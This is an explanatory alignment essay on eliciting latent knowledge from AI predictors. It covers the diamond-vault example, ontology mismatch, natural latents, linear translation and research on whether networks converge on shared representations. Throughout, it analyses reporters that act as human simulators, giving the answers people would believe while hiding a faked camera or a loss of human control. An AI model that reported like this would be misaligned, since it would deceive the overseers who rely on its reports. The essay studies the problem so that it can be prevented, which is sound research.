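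Given this requirement, the breaker can answer that gradient descent and science are different processes, and there is no particular reason to expect them to acquire the same knowledge with the same resources. Christiano and colleagues compare this to AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting how proteins fold. Training a more powerful successor might take far fewer resources than training a model that can also explain why a particular protein folds as it does. Suppose, for illustration, that the predictor takes 100 units of computation, safety work is limited to 10, and science would need 300 to acquire everything the predictor has learned. People will then learn only what science can acquire with 10 units. A reporter that reasons as well as possible with this improved human model will still pass training, but it will still fail when a plan uses anything beyond that model.

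Christiano and colleagues claim only that this looks plausible. They allow that a builder might yet show that groups of people doing science can learn anything that gradient descent can. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) lends the comparison some later support, observing that AlphaFold's discoveries have not yet become new human intuitions, unlike those of the game-playing programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero. But we can't infer from slow uptake how much effort an explanation would take.

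If gradient descent is so good at finding models, perhaps people should adopt the model it finds. The builder tries to do this with imitative generalisation, which searches for the change to the human model that lets people predict best. If the search works within the budget, it closes the gap between what science can find and what gradient descent can find. The hope is that the change adds the physics of transistors without altering what "diamond" and "robber" mean.

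In the worst case, though, the best model has no node for "diamond". People who adopt it can forecast the footage very well but can't say whether the diamond is in the vault, so they can't label anything except the footage. It would be worse if the model still had a "diamond" node but with a different meaning, because people might keep using the word without noticing the change.

Christiano and colleagues don't think this makes the problem hopeless. They imagine that aliens who are simulating our universe give us the code, along with a program that turns the simulation into video of ourselves walking around. Discovering the rules unaided might have taken us tens of thousands of years, but with the code we might learn within a few years how its parts correspond to ordinary objects. The right correspondence might be obvious once we had it. But to train a reporter, someone would have to spell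 out how people recognise the right correspondence, in a way that works for any model they might be given. Otherwise a search for a reporter may find another human simulator. So Christiano and colleagues turn from better labels to penalties on the reporter itself.

### Ontology mismatch

The missing diamond is an extreme case of ontology mismatch, where it isn't obvious how the basic things in the two models correspond. Christiano and colleagues describe lower-level, higher-level and messy mismatches.

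In a lower-level mismatch, the AI's model is built from smaller parts than ours. People might think in terms of rigid bodies and fluids while the AI's model has only atoms and empty space, or in terms of today's particle physics while the AI's model has vibrating strings. Christiano and colleagues don't consider this kind of mismatch very likely, though it is the easiest to picture. They also expect it to be one of the easier kinds to deal with, since scientists are good at working out how small structures make up larger ones.

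In a higher-level mismatch, the AI's model leaves out things people care about. It might forecast the distant future from principles about how ideas spread through societies, without representing what any individual believes or wants. One could still derive facts about individuals from those principles, and the AI would probably be good at forecasting what individuals say. This is dangerous because a reporter can then pass training by giving the answers people would give.

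A mismatch can also be messy. Rules of thumb about how to think might be tangled up with beliefs about particular things, or the model might be a web of correlations with no levels in it. This kind of mismatch worries Christiano and colleagues most. Their main example was the large language models of 2021, in which researchers could recognise some structures but much remained obscure. They granted that these models might work mostly with human concepts. They couldn't say whether finding the correspondence was 50% or 5% of the remaining problem.

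Chess offers some evidence for the more optimistic view. AlphaZero became superhuman by playing against itself, without seeing any human games or being rewarded for human-like play. Yet McGrath, Kapishnikov, Tomašev and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that they could accurately read many human chess concepts from its network. A method that looks for recurring patterns without human labels also found several that people could interpret. But AlphaZero and human players start from the same board, pieces and rules, so chess can only show whether two learners build similar concepts from shared basics, not what happens when one learner lacks a basic concept such as "pawn".

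### Can people learn what the machine knows?

A reporter has less to translate when people can learn more of the AI's model themselves. The most direct test of such learning so far also used AlphaZero. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for chess concepts that AlphaZero had and people lacked, then tried to teach them to grandmasters.

They treated a concept as a direction in the network's internal activations. Before it moves, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations and settles on one. Schut and colleagues took the activations z⁺ along the chosen continuation and z⁻ along rejected ones, and searched for a vector v that satisfied

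v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step. Among the vectors that did, they took the one whose entries had the smallest total absolute value, which tends to leave most entries at zero. Such a v stands for something that AlphaZero's plan has more of than the alternatives do. With the inequality reversed, it stands for something the plan avoids.

This produced many candidates, which the researchers narrowed down with two filters. They first tried to teach each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the right move in positions illustrating the concept, and checked that these positions taught it more than random positions from AlphaZero's games did. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct it better than patterns from human games could. This removed 27.1% of the remainder, leaving fewer than 2 in 100 of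 the original candidates.

The pupils were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first tried to solve a set of puzzles built from three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculations, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice. The study reports percentages, from which one can work out the counts:

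| Grandmaster | Before | After | Implied number solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 0, then 5, of 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 4, then 7, of 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 3, then 5, of 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 6, then 7, of 16 |

All four grandmasters improved, from a combined 13 correct out of 52 to 24. The sample was small, and no comparison group practised without seeing AlphaZero's calculations. The later puzzles may have been easier, or the players may have picked up a general feel for AlphaZero's style of play rather than a particular concept. The test on the earlier network included random positions to guard against this, but the human test did not. The 2023 paper says the grandmasters improved "notably". The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), says more cautiously that the results "suggest" an improvement.

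Individual results were mixed. On one concept, a grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles at first and two of the four later. On another, which involved playing for space while behind in material, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move before the lesson but missed it in a new position afterwards. Players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their written comments but chose a different one.

The players learned the concepts from examples, without definitions. Schut and colleagues say it is difficult to label the concepts without oversimplifying, and they describe one only roughly, as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board. So people may be able to use part of a learned model without being able to state it. This is encouraging for imitative generalisation, which needs people to use what the search finds, but less so for a reporter that has to answer in words. The study also doesn't show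 how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. Schut and colleagues tried only concepts that had already proved teachable to a network, and some of the rejected ones may have been useless rather than too hard for people.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites a 2023 finding by Shin and colleagues that human Go players have improved because of the unconventional moves of superhuman programs. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* says that for such a change, people must be able to easily recognise that the machine's strategy is better, learn it from one another and pass it on. Recognition is easy in board games because somebody wins, but the vault example has no such signal, since footage of a safe diamond looks the same as footage of a well-hidden theft.

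Ultra-strong machine learning is a stricter standard that requires a machine to improve people's performance beyond what they achieve by studying the examples on their own, so testing for it requires the comparison group that Schut and colleagues lacked. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) applied this standard to lessons on how to choose informative tests. Some participants studied alone, some received explanations that a language model had helped to write, and some received short explanations by experts. They all practised on electrical circuits and then tackled two other subjects with a similar structure. The study concluded that the explanations written with a language model's help did not yet suffice, though this applies to the language models of 2025.

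An explanation can also be convincing without being the machine's real reason, a risk that *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) raises about language models. It proposes judging a lesson by whether it lets scientists solve problems or predict observations that they couldn't before. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) suggests a test aimed more directly at the machine's concept. The pupil predicts whether the concept applies to new examples, and the tester compares these predictions with the machine's own values for those examples. A pupil who does well has learned to predict how the machine applies its concept, which is progress, but the concept may not correspond to anything true.

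### What translation into human concepts loses

If people can't learn the AI's whole model, a direct translator has to fit what it can into the human model, and the correspondence c discards the rest. In Christiano's example, the AI's model includes bacteria and the human's does not. Many different arrangements of bacteria translate to "Alice is sick", and the course of her illness looks random to the human. If the human model lacked even the concept of sickness, her coughing would be unexplained noise.

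A more alarming loss could occur if an AI's plan involved building machines so small and unfamiliar that the human model couldn't represent them. The translated plan would seem to leave people in charge, while computers made of these machines actually steered events. If asked whether people are in control, a direct translator might say yes and leave them in danger, even though it had translated everything the human model can represent.

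Christiano and colleagues limit what they ask of a reporter so that some of this loss doesn't count as failure. They aim for *narrow elicitation*, in which the reporter correctly answers questions that already make sense to the human and that would have unambiguous answers for someone who understood what was happening. The reporter doesn't have to explain new concepts or mention events the human can't ask about.

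Suppose there are tiny machines in Bob's brain, and Alice asks him for a random number between 1 and 10. He says 7 because a machine nudged one of his neurons. Christiano and colleagues would let the reporter call this chance, since the human model already treats the details of Bob's neurons as chance. Then Alice asks for the capital of France, and Bob says Paris. If the machines have replaced the part of his brain that remembers such things and produced the answer themselves, the reporter must not say that he learned it at school. The human model has a definite explanation for how people come to give such answers, and in this case it's false.

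The example of miasma is harder. Suppose people believe that flu comes from miasma, a kind of bad air, while the AI's model contains viruses. If ten people catch flu at a party, Christiano and colleagues would want the reporter to say that miasma was present, since something real causes this pattern of illness and "miasma" is the human word for it. If a poisoner had made the guests ill instead, the reporter should say there was no miasma, even though people would see the same pattern. Christiano and colleagues admit that the boundaries are fuzzy here, and they wouldn't count a failure of this kind against a training method. Translation can mislead people as well as omit information. The reporter correctly distinguishes infection from poisoning, but its answer leaves in place people's mistaken theory of disease and any remedies they base on it.

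Critics responding to ARC's announcement doubted that the unambiguous questions form a separate class. Charlie Steiner objected that whether something is "the same diamond" depends on how people model the world, so a search under pressure could find the odd cases in which the details of that model matter. An example from Christiano and colleagues, about a chair, offers a partial answer. A model made of constantly changing physical fields may contain no object that persists from 7:05 to 7:06, but the reporter can still treat the question of identity as one about causes and say whether the chair looks the same because nothing happened to it or because somebody swapped in a lookalike. This seems to help with lookalikes, though people's idea of "nothing happened" is also part of the human model that worried Steiner.

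Ramana Kumar questioned whether a fact can be unambiguous if no set of observations would let a person settle it. ARC's side replied that one can construct toy universes in which the diamond is plainly gone but no sequence of human actions would reveal it. They also conceded that ARC had no precise definition of "no ambiguity". The lack of a definition matters little as long as every proposed method fails on clear cases, but it would matter more for a method that had passed them all.

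### Why the loss may be tolerable

Christiano at first expected the loss in translation to be a severe problem. He later thought it was probably acceptable, though he was far from confident. His main reason is that events we can't understand harm us only through consequences we can understand. People don't need to evaluate every part of an AI's plan today, as long as the plan keeps them safe, leaves them free to think, and preserves their options. If their thinking goes well, they will eventually learn about the tiny machines and can then decide what to do about them.

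The machines might corrupt that thinking, but only by affecting something that the human model contains. Suppose they bias brain events that people had assumed were random, so that everyone slowly comes to favour making paperclips. The human model can't represent the machines, but it can represent a long run of supposedly random events that all push people towards making paperclips. An AI that understands the bias could point out this pattern without explaining how the machines work.

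The AI might look only a few weeks ahead, while the harm takes decades. Christiano answers that if the AI is using the tiny machines to cause trouble, or is able to prevent such trouble, it must be reasoning somehow about their long-term effects. The reporter could translate that reasoning. If computers built from the machines do the reasoning instead, the AI must either simulate those computers or understand in general terms why they produce the outcomes they do, and the reporter could translate either. This argument doesn't cover harm that the AI itself does not foresee, but no reporter could reveal that harm either.

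Christiano and colleagues sketch how people could guide a powerful AI using only narrow answers. A person can judge whether they will be fed, unharmed and free to think over the next 24 hours, so they choose which version of tomorrow's self to trust with further decisions. That future self chooses the next, and so on, until one is wise enough to judge the far future. Small mistakes could accumulate. If each daily handover had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of going irreversibly wrong, the chain would have about a 69% chance of surviving ten years. Christiano and colleagues reply that people already run this risk, since everyone's choices today shape who they are tomorrow.

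Deliberate manipulation is harder to deal with, and narrow elicitation would not detect it. Their example is a skillfully chosen ten-second advertisement that leads me, five years later, to devote my life to paperclips. I never notice anything wrong. They propose comparing possible futures that look equally good to me beforehand. If I could have watched any of a thousand advertisements, and only the one I saw leads me to devote my life to paperclips, then almost all my possible future selves would oppose doing so. The AI should give little weight to the one who supports it, even if nobody can explain how the advertisement worked.

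This requires the AI to say what would have happened if some other agent had acted differently. Christiano and colleagues think it fairly plausible that this will remain an open problem even if someone solves narrow elicitation. The AI may also be less capable than the manipulator, so it could know that manipulation was likely but be unable to work out the alternatives.

The comparison can also pick out the wrong future as the exception. Suppose people slowly lose their reason in any atmosphere except roughly the one they evolved in, too gradually for an observer to notice. Averaged over many possible atmospheres, madness is the normal result, so sanity looks like the exception. Christiano and colleagues would therefore let the AI depart from the average when one situation most resembles the conditions people are adapted to. They hope the AI can judge which unfamiliar conditions are safe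 for human thought by taking slow, cautious steps and using fairly simple reasoning, since no adversary is involved. But people would have trouble checking its judgement, because in this example they can't see the damage even when they look for it.

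## When one world model can be translated into another

Choosing between the human-comprehensible model and the predictor's learned model would matter much less if both contained the same useful concepts. A reporter could then find the predictor's version of "diamond" and use it to answer questions, and people who insisted on using only concepts they understood would lose little accuracy.

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth has a research agenda on this possibility, which he calls the natural abstraction hypothesis. The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* summarises it as the claim that basic features of the world lead almost all kinds of mind to divide the world up in the same ways.

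According to the essay, translation between world models will probably work for some concepts and not for others. Once an AI can reliably identify dogs, there may be no better way to do it than by the features people use, so a more advanced successor would have little reason to change the concept. But people have replaced their basic concepts in physics repeatedly since ancient Greece, and a more capable AI would probably replace them again. It would probably also invent concepts for particular tasks, as people invented "pawn" for chess.

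This is fairly good news for the vault's owner, who asks about an everyday object and doesn't need the reporter to explain the physics of the theft. But it is only an expectation about which concepts will survive.

### Natural latents

Two models can make exactly the same predictions and still have radically different internal structures, so one may not be translatable into the other. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine popularised this concern. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) look for conditions under which a particular concept can still be translated.

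They imagine two Bayesian agents, Alice and Bob, who have each learned a probabilistic model of the same environment. Both models cover two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, which might be two places or the same place at two times. Each agent explains these with latent variables of their own. Write Λ for Alice's latent and Λ′ for Bob's. Alice wants a guarantee that Λ is a function of Λ′, so that anyone who knew the value of Bob's latent could work out hers. She wants this to hold whatever latent Bob happens to use, within two assumptions:

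- *Agreement.* Both models give the same probabilities P(X₁, X₂) to what the agents might observe.
- *Mediation.* Each agent's latent accounts for everything that connects X₁ with X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ), and likewise for Λ′.

Rolls of a die with an unknown bias illustrate mediation. A run of sixes makes another six more likely, because it suggests that the die is biased towards sixes. Once you know the bias, earlier rolls don't help you predict later ones, so the bias is a mediator.

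Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice gets her guarantee if and only if her latent also meets a further condition:

- *Redundancy.* Either observable alone is enough to determine Λ. In symbols, Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

In a photograph of a bicycle, the bicycle's colour is redundant in this sense across small patches, since any patch reveals it. A latent that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is a *natural latent*. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is a good approximate example. Any sizeable chunk of the gas gives nearly the same temperature, and once you know the temperature, the detailed state of one chunk gives you almost no information about the state of a distant one.

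In the exact version of the proof, mediation makes X₁ and X₂ independent once the value of Bob's latent is fixed, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But both equal Alice's latent, so they always agree. Two independent quantities can always agree only if neither varies. Each value of Bob's latent therefore leaves just one possible value for Alice's, which is what she wanted.

She needs redundancy because Bob could use X₁ as his latent. The assumptions allow this, since X₂ adds no information about X₁ once X₁ is known. The guarantee then holds only if X₁ determines Λ. Bob could also use X₂, so X₂ must determine Λ too.

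In the vault example, the owner is Alice and the predictor is Bob. If the predictor's concepts explain the connection between X₁ and X₂, the owner's natural concept is some function of them, so the correspondence c exists at least for that concept. This holds even if the predictor's concepts are unnatural or unrecognisable.

Few real concepts meet these conditions exactly, and for many pairs of observables no natural latent exists. Wentworth and Lorell therefore prove an approximate version, which measures errors in bits of entropy, or average uncertainty (a fair coin flip has one bit). If the mediation condition fails by ε₁ bits and the redundancy condition by ε₂ bits, then Bob's latent leaves at most ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits of uncertainty about Alice's.

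In their worked example, Carol flips a coin 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same again. She starts by thinking every possible bias is equally likely. The two batches nearly always have the same majority unless the bias is very close to one half, so knowing the second batch leaves only about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first. Mediation holds exactly because the flips are independent given the bias. The theorem implies that the bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits.

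Wentworth and Lorell also suggest why different minds might converge on natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest variable that explains what two observables have in common, which should make it useful to a system that can pass only limited information between parts of its computation. It is also the largest variable that one can recover from either observable alone, which should make it useful to a system that must keep working when it loses an input. They offer these as intuitions and don't prove that training produces such systems.

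### Why redundancy is awkward for the vault

Redundancy requires that the answer be recoverable from each observable alone, but the owner most needs a reporter when the footage doesn't reveal the answer. The approximate theorem doesn't remove this difficulty, because the average error can be small even when the footage is misleading in rare, disastrous cases. In the earlier illustrative human model, where a hidden theft has a probability of 0.001, the footage leaves on average only about 0.011 bits of uncertainty about whether the diamond is safe. This is less than a fifth of the error in Carol's example, so the footage nearly determines the answer. But all the remaining uncertainty comes from the possibility that the picture is faked, and a search for good-looking footage may find just such a picture.

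A better choice of observables would be the contents of the vault at noon and at 12:05. The air molecules will have completely rearranged, but a diamond that was there at noon will almost certainly still be there. Wentworth and Lorell describe this pattern, in which one part of a system persists while the rest gets scrambled, as a typical source of natural latents. "Diamond present" should be natural over these two observables whether or not anyone has put a screen in front of the camera.

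The difficulty then lies in assuming that the owner and the predictor give the same probabilities to the contents of the vault. Training on footage checks only the predictor's forecasts of footage. The two may well agree about ordinary days, but they disagree sharply about the faking plan in the earlier example. A function that translates correctly on ordinary days might still work for such a plan, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this for predictor states that practically never occur on ordinary days.

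The theorem also does not identify the function. Wentworth and Lorell say that agents who want to communicate would still have to do the hard work of discovering which words refer to which natural latents.

### Linear translation

The search is easier if the function is simple. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) studies linear translations and works out what data would be enough to remove the ambiguity. The paper is about inferring what people value from their ratings of an AI's behaviour, so its results apply to reporters only by analogy, but the same algebra applies.

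They represent a case by a list of numbers, one for each feature, which record how strongly each feature is present. Let h(x) be the list for case x in terms of the human's features, and a(x) the list in terms of the AI's. A *linear ontology translation* is a matrix Ψ for which

Ψ a(x) = h(x) for every possible case x.

This means every human feature is a fixed weighted sum of the AI's features. Suppose the AI has separate features for "diamond on the pedestal", "diamond elsewhere in the vault" and "diamond outside the vault". The human feature "diamond in the vault" is their weighted sum with weights 1, 1 and 0.

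Lang and Forré think such translations exist because researchers have found many human concepts represented linearly inside language models. They add that an exact translation requires a very capable AI. For example, if one of the human's features is whether a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is correct, and the AI can't tell, no weighted sum of the AI's features will give the answer.

They then ask when people's judgements about some cases are enough to settle the rest. Their sufficient condition is that the judged cases, as people understand them, vary enough to *span* the possible ones, meaning that the feature list of any possible case is a weighted sum of the judged cases' feature lists. The reason this works is simplest for a linear reporter, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. If a new case is a weighted sum of judged cases, the reporter's answer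 on it is the same weighted sum of its answers on those cases. Any two linear reporters that match people's judgements must therefore agree on the new case too.

### Diamond visible and diamond present

The smallest useful example has two features. Let v be 1 if the camera shows a diamond and 0 if it doesn't, and let p be 1 if there really is a diamond in the vault and 0 if there isn't. A linear reporter answers the question "Is the diamond there?" with

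αv + βp,

where 1 means yes and 0 means no. In the training cases nobody tampers with the camera, so v and p always agree. When both are 1 the right answer is 1, which requires α + β = 1. When both are 0 every such reporter gives 0, whatever its weights. So the training data fix the sum of the weights but say nothing about how to divide it:

| Reporter | α | β | Both 1 | Both 0 | Visible but absent |
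|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human simulator | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Direct translator | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal mixture | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

A million more training cases in which v and p agree wouldn't determine α and β, but one correctly labeled case in which they differ would. Suppose a thief puts up a screen so clumsily that the owner notices and correctly labels the case 0. Here v is 1 and p is 0, so α must be 0 and β must be 1. A case without a theft would also work. If the owner hangs a cloth over the camera while she stands in the vault looking at the diamond, then v is 0, p is 1 and the correct label is 1, which again gives α = 0 and β = 1.

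The label has to be right, though. If the screen fools the owner and she labels that case 1, the equations give α = 1 and β = 0, so one wrong label is enough to select the human simulator.

Lang and Forré propose avoiding this by treating a judgement as evidence about the situation the person *believed* she was judging. The owner who was fooled thought the diamond was both visible and present. If we record her label against that case, we learn only that α + β = 1, which we already knew. Her mistake then does no harm, and the case with the cloth over the camera can still determine α and β.

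In their own version of this, a person rates code for four features: vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. They rate four pieces of code and overlook a vulnerability in one of them. From these ratings alone, one can't rule out that the person likes vulnerabilities. If they also rate a fifth piece in which they do spot a vulnerability, the ambiguity disappears, even though they never notice the one they missed.

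The method requires knowing what people believed about each case, expressed in terms of the AI's features. Lang and Forré suggest asking a language model to think like a typical human evaluator, or using an earlier version of the AI, which they hope has the same blind spots as people. They call this the most speculative part of their proposal, which is purely theoretical.

They also point out that, in practice, the condition requires any bad feature that could ever occur to be one that people sometimes notice. This is much less demanding than noticing it every time, but it is still a lot to ask. For example, we could add a third feature to the vault, q, which is 1 if a thorough investigator would conclude that the diamond is there. Cloths and clumsy screens separate v from p. But they don't fool a thorough investigator, so q and p still agree in every labelled case, which is the transistor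 problem from the previous section.

### Do different networks learn the same concepts?

Both sets of results are conditional, and only observation can show whether real minds share concepts. Wentworth and Lorell start from evidence that they might. Babies learn new words from a few examples, so they must have identified most of the likely meanings before hearing the word. Researchers can also merge separately trained neural networks with some success, which would be surprising if the networks had nothing in common.

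In 2024 Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, a bolder claim that as networks become more capable, their internal representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some learn from images and others from text. Their main test used 1,024 pairs of images and captions from Wikipedia. A vision model turned each image into a list of numbers, and a language model did the same for each caption. For each pair, they found the ten images nearest to its image and the ten captions nearest to its caption, then counted how many pairs appeared in both sets. The overlap was larger for more capable language models.

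Several groups have since tested how strong this evidence is. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found two reasons larger networks can look more alike than they are. First, some measures of similarity rise with the length of the lists of numbers being compared, even for unrelated data. Second, researchers usually report the best match between any layer of one network and any layer of the other, so deeper networks get more chances to match by luck. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling the pairs, so that images were no longer matched with their own captions, and measuring how much similarity remained.

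They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between the language model's ability and a standard measure that compares the overall pattern of similarities fell from 0.86 to 0.45. When they measured shared neighbours instead, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which items are close to each other, but not on the distances between them or on the overall geometry.

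*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues in reply that this comparison changed two things at once. The measure that survived was local and ignored distances, while the ones that failed were global and relied on distances. The paper therefore introduces a global measure that ignores distances. For each network, it finds the set of links with the shortest total length that connects all the items, then counts the links that appear in both networks' sets. Agreement on these links also survived the correction, and it generally rose with the networks' capacity. Agreement weakened when the lengths of the shared links also had to match. This suggests that networks mostly share which items belong together.

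The evidence on fine distinctions is less encouraging. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the neighbour test with far more items to choose from. With 1,024 items, an image and its caption shared on average 1.35 of their ten nearest neighbours, compared with about 0.1 by chance. With 15 million items, they shared 0.08. That is still far above chance, but it means most images shared no near neighbours with their captions.

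Koepke and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a car. In a small collection, its nearest neighbour may be the only other car, for both the vision model and the language model. In a large one, the vision model's nearest neighbour may be a car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same make of car. Agreement between networks of the same kind did not fall in this way as the collection grew. Koepke and colleagues also found that the advantage of stronger language models levels off among recent ones. They conclude that image and text networks share broad categories but organise the details differently.

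Researchers have not settled on how to interpret the evidence that networks' representations converge. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls this evidence "overwhelming" but adds that nobody agrees on what the representations are converging to. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues that what two networks share depends on the criterion used to compare them. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests that part of the measured agreement may be spurious correlation, and that it would be better to test how a network uses its representations to do a task.

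The agreement found so far is of limited use for a reporter. An owner who wants to tell a diamond from a good replica needs fine distinctions, and the evidence is best for coarse ones. The tests also give both networks matching observations, a picture and a description of it, so they mostly measure agreement about what is visible and don't show whether the networks would agree about something the picture hides. People took the photographs and wrote the captions, so some of the convergence may reflect shared human habits. A network that learned mainly from sensors might have less in common with us.

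### Mappings that make the answers come out true

Even if the right translation exists, training still has to find it among the wrong ones, and the labels only determine which answers have to come out true. A mapping could send the word "diamond" to the predictor's representation of eggs, as long as everything the labels assert about diamonds is also true of eggs. A French speaker can correct a mistranslation from French, but the predictor can't correct a wrong mapping, because the only feedback comes from the people who wrote the labels.

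Some of these mappings fit the data by accident, and more data rules them out. For example, a predictor might have 1,000 internal yes-or-no features that have nothing to do with diamonds and behave like independent coin flips. There are about 166 million ways to choose three of them and take a majority vote. With 20 labelled cases, each vote has about a one in a million chance of matching every label, so we should expect roughly 158 meaningless mappings that fit perfectly. With 40 cases, we should expect far fewer than one.

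Other mappings fit the data for a systematic reason, so no amount of clean data rules them out. For example, if the predictor models the owner as well as the vault, it may represent what she will say. A reporter could map "the diamond is in the vault" to the predictor's representation of "the owner will say the diamond is in the vault". It would then be reading the predictor's learned model, as a direct translator does, but giving the answers of a human simulator.

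A reporter could even construct a new mapping for each question. Gödel's completeness theorem shows that any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic (the standard logic of "all" and "some") is true under some interpretation, and logicians know how to build one. A reporter might first work out what people would say and then find an interpretation of the predictor's internal state that makes it true, in which case the interpretation would have no influence on the answer.

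A related worry is that the predictor itself may contain human concepts only as facts about what humans say. Someone who wants to forecast a jeweller's valuations needs to know which stones will pass the jeweller's tests, and a good enough imitation passes them too. The concept of a real diamond, which the jeweller is trying to apply, is less useful for this forecast than the fallible procedure he follows. So a network that learned mostly by predicting people could accurately model how they use the word "diamond" without representing whether the diamond is there.

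Natural latents partly solve the problem of wrong mappings. If two latents are both natural over the same observables, each is a function of the other, so they carry the same information under different names. This rules out mapping the diamond to the predictor's representation of eggs, because that representation doesn't explain why the diamond's presence or absence in the vault is the same at noon and at five past. The structure of the predictor's model therefore partly replaces the French speaker. The labels only have to settle names, such as which value means "present" and which means "absent", and a few easy cases could be enough for that.

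But which latents are natural depends on the choice of observables. Suppose X₁ is the camera footage and X₂ is the owner's report of what she saw. Both carry information about how the vault looks. "The diamond appears to be there" is roughly natural over this pair, since it can be read off either one and explains why they agree. "The diamond is there" is not natural, because a good screen can make both the footage and the report indicate a diamond that is missing. A search for natural latents over these observables would therefore find the human simulator's concept, and a theorem would support that result.

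The theorem also clarifies the worry about the jeweller. If a predictor assigns the same probabilities as we do to the contents of the vault at two times, and can account for the connection between them, then its latents must determine whether the diamond is there. A network that has learned only what people say about diamonds doesn't meet these assumptions, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Whether a predictor meets them depends on what it had to learn to make its forecasts. The case that it does is fairly strong for a predictor that has to forecast what a camera will show after the screen comes down, and weaker for one that only has to forecast what people will write about it.

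Lang and Forré's condition excludes every unintended linear mapping once the labelled cases are varied enough. However, it does not rule out a mapping that agrees with the truth in all the cases people understand, such as "what a thorough investigator would conclude".

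## Whether simpler models predict better outside their training range

A world model that people understand will usually be simpler than the one a large network learned. If simpler models also predicted better in unfamiliar conditions, requiring an understandable model would reduce accuracy less than expected, and might even improve it. This question is only about forecasts, so we can study it without a reporter.

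The idea that simplicity helps combines three claims: that simple models overfit less (they are less likely to mistake noise in their training data for a pattern), that simple models extrapolate better, and that comprehensible models extrapolate better. The evidence for the first claim is strong, but people often use it as though it supported the other two.

### What the theory of overfitting guarantees

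In 1994 the philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober used a result by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike to explain why simpler theories tend to predict better. Norton (2012), in *Simplicity in Model Selection*, calls this a revelation for philosophers of science, who had thought that judging simplicity took the highest level of insight and now had something close to a mechanical rule for it.

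Suppose we fit a curve with k adjustable numbers to n measurements, each with a random error of variance σ². A straight line has two adjustable numbers and a parabola has three. If the true curve is one of those we could have fitted, then in ordinary least-squares fitting the average squared errors are

- σ²(1 − k/n) on the measurements we used, and
- σ²(1 + k/n) on fresh measurements taken at the same points.

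The error is smaller on the old measurements than on the new ones because the adjustable numbers have partly fitted noise that doesn't recur. With 20 measurements and a noise variance of σ² = 1, a curve with two adjustable numbers has an average squared error of 0.9 on old data and 1.1 on new data. A curve with ten fits the old data more closely, with an error of 0.5, but its error on new data rises to 1.5.

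Akaike's criterion corrects for this with a penalty. In this setting it ranks types of curve by

(sum of squared errors)/σ² + 2k,

and the lowest score wins. The average scores are 18 + 4 = 22 for two adjustable numbers and 10 + 20 = 30 for ten. Dividing by 20 gives 1.1 and 1.5 again, so the criterion estimates the error on fresh data without needing any. Simplicity doesn't win automatically, since a straight line through strongly curved data will fit so badly that its small penalty can't save it.

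The guarantee covers only fresh data of the same kind. Moll, Steel and Montgomery point out in *AIC and the challenge of complexity* that the criterion assumes the same probability distribution generates both the data used for fitting and the data to be predicted. They argue that forecasts of the future are unlikely to meet this condition, and that philosophers and scientists often overlook it. Rabinowicz and Rosset (2020) make a similar point about where the new measurements lie in *Assessing prediction error at interpolation and extrapolation points*, and propose error estimates that account for it. But measurements on one side of a boundary can't show how the curve bends on the other side without an added assumption about the curve.

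The count of adjustable numbers also depends on how one classifies the curve. Forster and Sober noticed that, after fitting a curve with ten adjustable numbers, one could declare the fitted curve to be its own type. It would then have no adjustable numbers and would avoid the penalty. The count is meaningful only if one chooses the type of curve independently of the data.

Even the claim about overfitting has exceptions. Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025), in *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?*, review evidence that models with more adjustable numbers than data points can predict surprisingly well, even from noisy data. They distinguish two senses in which a model can be simple. It can be inflexible, fitting few patterns of data, or it can have few meaningful parts, such as causes or mechanisms. Quantum electrodynamics, the physical theory of light and charged particles, is simple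 only in the first sense, because it has many parts but makes such precise predictions that hardly any data would fit it other than what is actually observed.

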